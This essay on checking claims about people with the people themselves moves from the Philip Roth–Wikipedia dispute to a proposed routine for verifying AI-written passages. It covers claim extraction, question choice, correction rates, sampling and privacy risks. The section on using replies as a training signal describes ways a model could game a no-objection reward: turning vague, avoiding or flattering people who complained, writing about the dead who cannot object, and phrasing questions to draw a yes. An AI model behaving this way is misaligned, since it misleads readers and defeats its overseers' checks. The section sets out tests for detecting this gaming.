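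Oliver Keyes, a Wikipedia editor who also worked as a contractor for the foundation that runs the site, defended Wikipedia's decision by arguing that readers should be able to check an article for themselves (The ed17 and Theopolisme, 2012, *Editor's response to Roth draws Internet attention*). He also imagined a system that would email people to ask for facts about themselves, but rejected it because people could falsely "correct" an article to make themselves look better.

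That is a good objection to changing an article on the subject's word alone, but a weaker one to asking the subject, because editors could use the answer to look for evidence or report it as the subject's own account. An editor defended the entry on the article's discussion page. *Open Letterer* (2012), a post on the blog The Longest Now, quotes that defence but accepts that people need an easier way to put their own statements on record than publishing them elsewhere.

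Publication in *The New Yorker* left little doubt that the statement was Roth's, but it added no new evidence. Keyes complained that several news organisations repeated Roth's account without checking it. The journalist Virginia Heffernan, who had worked at the magazine, recalled that in the very rare cases when a fact couldn't be checked, it was left "on author", meaning on the author's word. The Longest Now's *What Wroth Roth Wrought* (2012) quotes her contrasting this with Wikipedia, where everything needs a source.

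### How an honest subject can be wrong

Roth wrote that he had never, to his knowledge, been in the company of any member of Broyard's family. But Salon's *Does Philip Roth know what inspired his novel?* (2012) reproduces a Facebook post in which Broyard's daughter Bliss said her father had introduced her to Roth at a party on 23 November 1988, the eve of the Macy's parade. She was 22 and it was her first literary party, so she was not surprised that she remembered it and Roth might not.

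The parade takes place on Thanksgiving, which fell on 24 November that year, so her date is right, although this does not prove that she met Roth. She had a stake too, as Broyard's daughter and because she had written a book about him. But it is possible that neither of them lied. A brief introduction can matter a great deal to one person and very little to the other, who may then forget it. The two accounts also differ about how well the men knew each other. Roth said they had spent about 30 minutes together in all, while she described a long walk in Central Park in the 1980s.

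A subject may also see only part of what happened. Lindqvist might sincerely say that the shop nearly closed in 2020 because customers stayed away, without knowing that an employee was stealing. She can describe her own worry better than anyone else, but the accountant may know more about what caused it.

People can be mistaken about their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Roth could have drawn on something he had heard about Broyard and still honestly left him out of his account of the novel's origins.

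In the letter, Roth recalls that on the day he met Broyard in 1958, someone told him of a rumour that Broyard had a black ancestor. Roth paid little attention to it. In 2008 he had told Bloomberg that he didn't know Broyard was black, which is consistent with the letter if "know" means more than hearing a rumour. A reader who asked only whether Roth knew would have missed the rumour.

Roth may also have used "inspired" to mean the event that started him writing, while the critics meant a resemblance they saw in the finished book. Tumin's ordeal could explain the accusation against Silk, and Broyard's life could have influenced the story of Silk's hidden ancestry. Roth denied that it had, and said some people had wondered whether Tumin was also passing as white.

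Bliss Broyard thought Roth should have the last word on who inspired his characters, but not on what other people concluded about them. An editor could likewise ask Roth which event gave him the idea and attribute the answer to him. Critics made the comparison with Anatole Broyard, so the article can report it as theirs without Roth's agreement.

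## How an oversight system could send claims to the people they describe

Wikipedia's editors handled Philip Roth's objection one message at a time. An organisation that publishes thousands of AI-written passages about people would need a routine for deciding which claims to check, and with whom. It could have seven steps:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Decide who could know whether each claim is true.
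3. Check records, recordings and the writer's own material.
4. Contact the subject about whatever remains.
5. Ask a neutral question that doesn't contain the answer.
6. Weigh the reply, allowing for what the subject stands to gain.
7. Publish the claim, qualify it or drop it.

No published system appears to do all of this, but existing systems perform several of the steps separately. The table shows how the routine might handle the newsletter paragraph about Rosa Lindqvist, with invented replies:

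| Claim | Records | Question | Her reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She registered the shop in 2011 | The company register agrees | None | | Publish |
| The city fined the shop $400 | Municipal records agree | None | | Publish |
| The shop nearly closed in 2020 | Nothing found | How was business that winter? | "Awful. I told the landlord I might leave." | Publish as her account |
| She had promised her father to carry on | Nothing found | What made you carry on? | "I couldn't think what else to do." | Drop |
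| "I never wanted to be anybody's boss" | No notes or recording | Have you spoken to anyone from the newsletter? | "No." | Drop |

Her answer about carrying on doesn't prove that she made no promise, but it leaves the newsletter with no reason to print one.

### Splitting the text into claims

Language models can already split text into claims quite reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, but another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. A subject who receives "She had promised him she would" can't confirm or deny it. The instructions in *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for tracing answers to research papers, require each claim to be understandable by itself and to make a single assertion that someone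 could check.

If a model corrects a strange claim while copying it, the person it describes will confirm something that isn't in the text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the model to copy every claim exactly, however implausible. But the same instructions allow at most ten claims per answer, and the short paragraph about Lindqvist contains at least eleven.

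A long sentence can also make several claims at once. If Lindqvist answered "yes" to "She nearly closed but kept going because she had promised her father", her answer would not show which claims she was confirming. A model could split the sentence into separate claims, but *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that a model asked to repair a bad split can join other claims together.

Some tools also discard the claims that matter most here. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a method that keeps only claims that reliable outside sources could confirm, so it leaves out personal experiences such as "My grandpa assembled a TV". That makes sense because the method checks claims against Google Search results. An oversight system would have to keep the claim about the grandfather and mark it for a person to check.

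### Choosing the question and the person

Models are not yet good at working out what to ask people. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. In each task, a simulated person knew facts that were missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. For example, it might matter that one van had to be back by 10:00 but not that another had to be back by 10:40.

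The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks when they had to ask for the missing information, compared with 5–28% when they received every fact at the start. They could use the information but often failed to ask for it. A model checking the newsletter might likewise ask Lindqvist about her stock of copper pipe but not whether she gave an interview.

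Tang and colleagues also ran 79 sessions with 19 human participants. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. The participants had instructions to answer only specific questions, which may have made them less forthcoming. Still, a developer who tests this routine on simulated subjects will probably expect too much from real ones. If Lindqvist replies only "that's wrong", the system should ask which part.

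Each task had one obvious person to ask, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can choose the right one. In practice, a business's reply may come from an employee who doesn't know the answer. Google phones and texts businesses to check their listings, and DAC Group's *Google Texting Businesses to Validate Google Business Profile Information* (2023) notes this risk. A mistake about opening hours does little harm, but an employee who guesses whether the owner nearly closed the shop could cause a false story to be published.

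### Checking records before interrupting anyone

Searching records first saves the subject's time, but at some point it makes more sense to ask them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this choice mathematically. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain a fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next search's chance falls to 21%, after two to 14%, and after three to 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

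In their model, an AI agent can also send its question early, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. A newsletter could write to Lindqvist a week before publication and keep looking through public records while it waits. But the model assumes that every answer is correct, so it doesn't cover how to judge whether a reply is accurate.

Google's business listings come closest to a working version of the routine. To check listed hours, Google has compared them with business websites, street images and the hours of similar shops nearby, and in some countries it has also phoned the business, according to MapsPeople's *Google Maps keeps your business information up-to-date with AI*. Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reports that the company's automated calls had led to more than three million updates by 2020.

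But Google doesn't always ask business owners first. Search Engine Land's *Google may update business hours in local listings with AI* describes a model that classifies listed hours as wrong and replaces them with its own predictions. The owner then has to notice and report any mistakes.

### AI agents that make phone calls

An AI agent can now make many of these calls. In November 2026, a Google Gemini feature that can phone businesses became free to use in six countries (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). In one example, Gemini called two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked an appointment in under five minutes. It immediately identified itself as an AI, and businesses can opt out of such calls (Newsroom America, 2026, *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*).

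AI systems have also conducted whole interviews. The AI interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) identified itself at the start and gave people the chance to end the survey. A publisher should do the same and say which text it is checking. But these systems book appointments or follow a prepared questionnaire, and asking someone about a dead parent requires more tact.

### The chance that an error gets corrected

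If nobody asks her, an error about Lindqvist gets corrected only if she sees the text, notices the error and reports it, and the publisher then acts. The chance of correction is the product of four probabilities:

P(corrected) = P(sees the text) × P(notices, if she sees it) × P(reports, if she notices) × P(publisher acts, if she reports)

Even if each step succeeded half of the time, the publisher would correct only about 6% of errors.

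Newspapers do much worse. According to Slate's figures for Maier's survey, 10.7% of the people who found errors had complained, and newspapers corrected 3.1% of the stories those people complained about. The 10.7% covers the first three steps together, because nobody recorded how many people had seen the story or noticed the error before the questionnaire arrived. Multiplying the two rates gives about one correction for every 300 flawed stories.

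People may complain even less often than this. At a newspaper in Raleigh, only 1% of those who found mistakes had contacted the paper, according to WNYC Studios. An easier way to complain might help, but many people ignore even a single button. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a trial of an AI system for searching health data, in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 47 of 354 chats (13%). Those users were already reading the answers, which were not about them.

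### An example with 1,000 passages

Suppose a publisher puts out 1,000 AI-written passages, each about a different person, and the newspaper rates apply. About 490 passages would contain a factual error that the subject could recognise. The publisher can wait for complaints or send each person their passage and ask about it. In Maier's survey, 69% of people replied, and this example assumes that the others' stories had just as many errors.

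| | Waiting for complaints | Asking everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with an error | 490 | 490 |
| Passages whose subject reports it | 52 | 338 |
| Corrected, if the publisher acts on 3.1% of reports | 2 | 10 |
| Corrected, if it acts on 46% | 24 | 155 |

The 46% is the share of factual complaints that San Jose reporters accepted when a researcher put the complaints to them. Asking people produces more than six times as many reports as waiting for complaints, but a publisher that asks everyone and then handles the reports as the newspapers did would correct only ten passages. If it waited for complaints and took them seriously, it would correct more than twice as many. A publisher should therefore decide who will handle the replies before sending any questions.

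The true rates for AI-written text could be very different from the newspaper rates assumed here. Many people in newspaper stories gave an interview and knew to look out for the article, but someone described by a chatbot may never see the answer. If subjects were only a tenth as likely to see AI-written passages about themselves as newspaper stories, the 52 complaints would fall to about five. Asking everyone would still produce the same number of reports, because the publisher sends each person the passage.

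But fewer people might answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) gave companies four weeks to correct what it said about 30 AI products. Only 23% responded in any way, and four sent substantive comments. If 23% of the subjects of the 1,000 passages replied, they would report about 113 errors. If only four in 30 replied, they would report about 65, not many more than the 52 complaints that arrive without anyone asking.

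### Estimating the error rate from a sample

A publisher that only wants to know how often its text is wrong doesn't need to ask 1,000 people. Stray suggested that a newsroom producing 1,000 stories a month could check 60 of them, chosen at random. He put the margin of error at about 10 percentage points either way. For an error rate near half, it is closer to 12:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) × √(940 ÷ 999) ≈ 0.12

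The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the last term lowers the margin slightly because the newsroom has checked part of the total. To get the margin down to 10 points, the newsroom would need to check about 88 stories. Pooling three months of checks, at 60 a month, would bring it down to about 7 points.

The system must choose passages at random because complaints come disproportionately from people with something at stake. A random sample also helps the publisher estimate what share of errors it has corrected. If the sample indicates that between 370 and 610 of the 1,000 passages contain errors, and the publisher has corrected 20, it has fixed between 3% and 5% of those with errors. Without the sample, the publisher couldn't tell whether 20 corrections covered nearly all the errors or only a few.

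Rosenberg (2011), in *‘There’s No Problem!’ Newsrooms in Denial About Rampant Errors*, argues that a neutral third party should keep the record of complaints. The same party could choose the sample of passages to check, since a publisher might be tempted to leave out those it already doubts.

Sampling doesn't solve the problem of people who don't reply. If half reply and 60% of those report an error, as in the Swiss newspaper survey, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. In general:

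- lowest possible rate = share who reply × share of those who report an error
- highest possible rate = lowest possible rate + share who stay silent

The gap between the lowest and highest possible error rates equals the share of people who don't reply, so a higher reply rate narrows it. If 90% replied and 60% of them reported an error, the range would narrow to 54–64%. Writing to 6,000 people instead of 60 would still leave a gap of 50 percentage points if half of them ignored the letter.

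A remedy that takes less work is to follow up with only some of the people who don't reply. Suppose 30 of the 60 don't answer. The publisher picks ten of them at random and keeps trying until it has reached all ten. If four report an error, the best estimate of the error rate is 40% for the silent half and 50% for everyone. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the publisher no longer has to guess whether silent subjects resemble the others. The estimate still covers only what subjects consider an error, and some of them will be wrong.

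### When replies become a training signal

A developer could also use the replies to train the model, for example by rewarding it for every passage that draws no objection. No published work appears to have tried this with replies from the people described. Such training would reward accuracy, but also anything else that prevents objections.

**The model may become vague.** Nobody is likely to dispute "Lindqvist has faced challenges over the years". To detect this, the developer can count how many specific, confirmed claims each passage contains before and after training. The score used by Song and colleagues is a useful starting point, because it penalises an answer for saying too little as well as for being wrong. With a target of ten claims, it works out as:

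score = 2 × correct claims ÷ (all claims + 10)

This formula applies when the passage has ten or fewer correct claims. A vague passage with two claims, both correct, scores 0.33. A specific passage with ten claims, eight of them correct, scores 0.8, even though its subject could object to two of them. The developer would have to count a claim as correct when the subject confirms it, because the original method leaves out personal experiences.

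The same score would make a poor training reward because it would encourage a model to print guesses about people's lives. A model with eight correct claims out of ten could raise its expected score by adding any claim with a better than 40% chance of being true. The developer should use the score to test for vagueness but not to train the model.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) discusses a similar problem, in which rating public figures on their accuracy could encourage them to say nothing interesting or to delete old statements. It suggests tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes statements. A publisher could likewise track how many claims its system drops and whether those claims were true.

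**A model that chooses whom to write about may learn to avoid people who have complained before.** The developer can check for this by comparing the people the model chose with the full list it chose from. If 10% of the people on the list have complained but only 3% of the new passages are about them, the model is probably avoiding them. An editor could prevent this by assigning the subjects.

A model that can't choose its subjects could still treat people who complain differently, by writing less about them or flattering them. To test this, the developer can give it the same facts about two invented people and say that one of them has complained. The two passages should be equally detailed and critical. The developer can also compare claims with public records and count how many errors favour the subject. If training makes the errors more flattering, the model has probably learned that people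 seldom object to praise.

**The model may write about people who cannot reply.** Suppose a passage earns one point if nobody objects and none if somebody does. At the reply rates above, 30% of passages about people the publisher can reach would draw an objection, so those passages would earn 0.7 points on average. Passages about the dead would always earn a full point. The model could raise its score by choosing subjects who can't reply, without becoming more accurate.

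When someone doesn't reply, the developer should treat the silence as missing information and give the model no points for it. Even then, training would do little to discourage errors about people who never reply. The developer can test for this by checking claims against public records and comparing the error rates for people who can and can't reply. If accuracy improves only for those who can, the model has learned which people are likely to check its work.

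The model that writes the passages should not also write the questions, because it could learn to phrase them so that people say yes. The developer should also hold back some replies from training. If the passages improve when judged by the replies used for training but not when judged by the held-back replies, the model is exploiting some weakness in the process.

### Revealing a reader's question

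Contacting the person a claim describes can expose the reader who asked about them. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord has ever been convicted of fraud. If the chatbot's company then phones the landlord, he learns that someone is asking about him and may guess who. For a woman asking about a violent former partner, the call could be dangerous.

The routine therefore suits text that a publisher already plans to print. When someone asks a chatbot a private question, it can check the claim against public records and leave it out if they don't confirm it. A company could also ask people on a fixed schedule to review a summary of what its chatbot says about them, so that the request would not reveal who had asked. But the company would then hold something like a credit bureau's file on each person, and the chatbot might still tell readers something different from the summary.

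The request can also reveal private information about the subject. If the system texts the shop's phone about the shop's debts in 2020, the message might reach an employee who knew nothing about them. The system should first say only that a publisher would like to check some details with Lindqvist, then send the questions once she has confirmed who she is.

### Warning someone under investigation

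A reporter who suspects Lindqvist's supplier of selling faulty pipe has a good reason not to call the supplier first, because he might destroy the test results. The reporter can usually postpone the call until the documents are safe. An automated system might not recognise the risk, so it should need a person's approval before sending any request that concerns alleged wrongdoing.

If contact is still unsafe just before publication, a senior editor should decide whether the other evidence is strong enough, and the article should say that nobody approached the person.

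### Burdening people with requests

If each answer takes five minutes, checking all 1,000 passages would take the subjects 83 hours in total, while checking a sample of 60 would take five. Someone whom many publishers write about could get requests every day.

Businesses may already be facing something similar. Meta's assistant Muse can now phone American businesses for paying subscribers, and Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, expects such assistants to greatly increase demand on phone lines. Google says it limits how often it calls a business for the same information and avoids calling late at night, but one company's limits don't help much if 20 others are calling too.

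*Value of Information* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should ask a question only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose a claim that Lindqvist nearly went bankrupt has a 10% chance of being false and would do $200 of damage if it were. If asking her would catch the error 80% of the time, the question is worth $16, which justifies five minutes of her time. A mistake about whether she stocks copper pipe might cost her $1, so at the same probabilities, that question is worth only 8 cents.

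The paper's method weighs the burden on a user who wants the task done. Lindqvist never asked for a newsletter article, which is a reason to give her time more weight. She should also be able to refuse all further requests without the publisher treating her refusal as consent.

### People who cannot be asked

Many people are hard to contact even when a publisher knows who they are. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), researchers wanted to survey the owners of 1,494 AI agents, each linked to an account on the social network X. They found a usable email address for 58. They could reach another 1,180 only by direct message on X, and had no way to reach the remaining 256 (17%). Of the 58 email addresses, 21 were shared ones, such as "info@", which someone other than the owner might read.

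If the subject has died, relatives may know some of the facts, but they have their own feelings and perhaps an inheritance to protect. Lindqvist can say what she promised her father, but not what he thought of the promise. If the subject is a child, a publisher would normally go through a parent. The parent can confirm the child's age but may not know what happened at school, or may be the person the claim accuses. The publisher should leave out a private claim if the only person who could confirm it can't safely be asked.

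Such a rule will remove some true and important statements, especially about the dead. Historians can write valuable accounts of people they can't consult. They rely on letters, diaries and witnesses, and tell readers which source each claim comes from. An AI system can do the same if it has a real source. It should not fill gaps with plausible details just because the person can't object.

### Subjects who disagree

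One claim can describe several people. Suppose the newsletter says that Lindqvist and her supplier fell out because she refused to pay for faulty pipe. The system should first split this sentence into separate claims, because invoices may show whether she paid and a test may show whether the pipe was faulty, but only she and the supplier can say why they fell out.

It should ask each of them before either sees the other's answer, so that neither can adjust their account to fit. If both say that the pipe caused the quarrel, the newsletter can print it with more confidence, since they had opposing interests. If he says she was always rude to his drivers, the newsletter can give both explanations and attribute them, or say only that the two stopped doing business.

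The system should ask how each person knows what they report, rather than just count how many people support each account. Three of the supplier's employees might support his account of the quarrel, but if none of them was there, they add little to what he said.

If the newsletter dropped every disputed claim, the supplier could also veto Lindqvist's account of her own decision by objecting to it. He should be able to respond to what she says about him, but she should be the one to explain why she stayed open in 2020.
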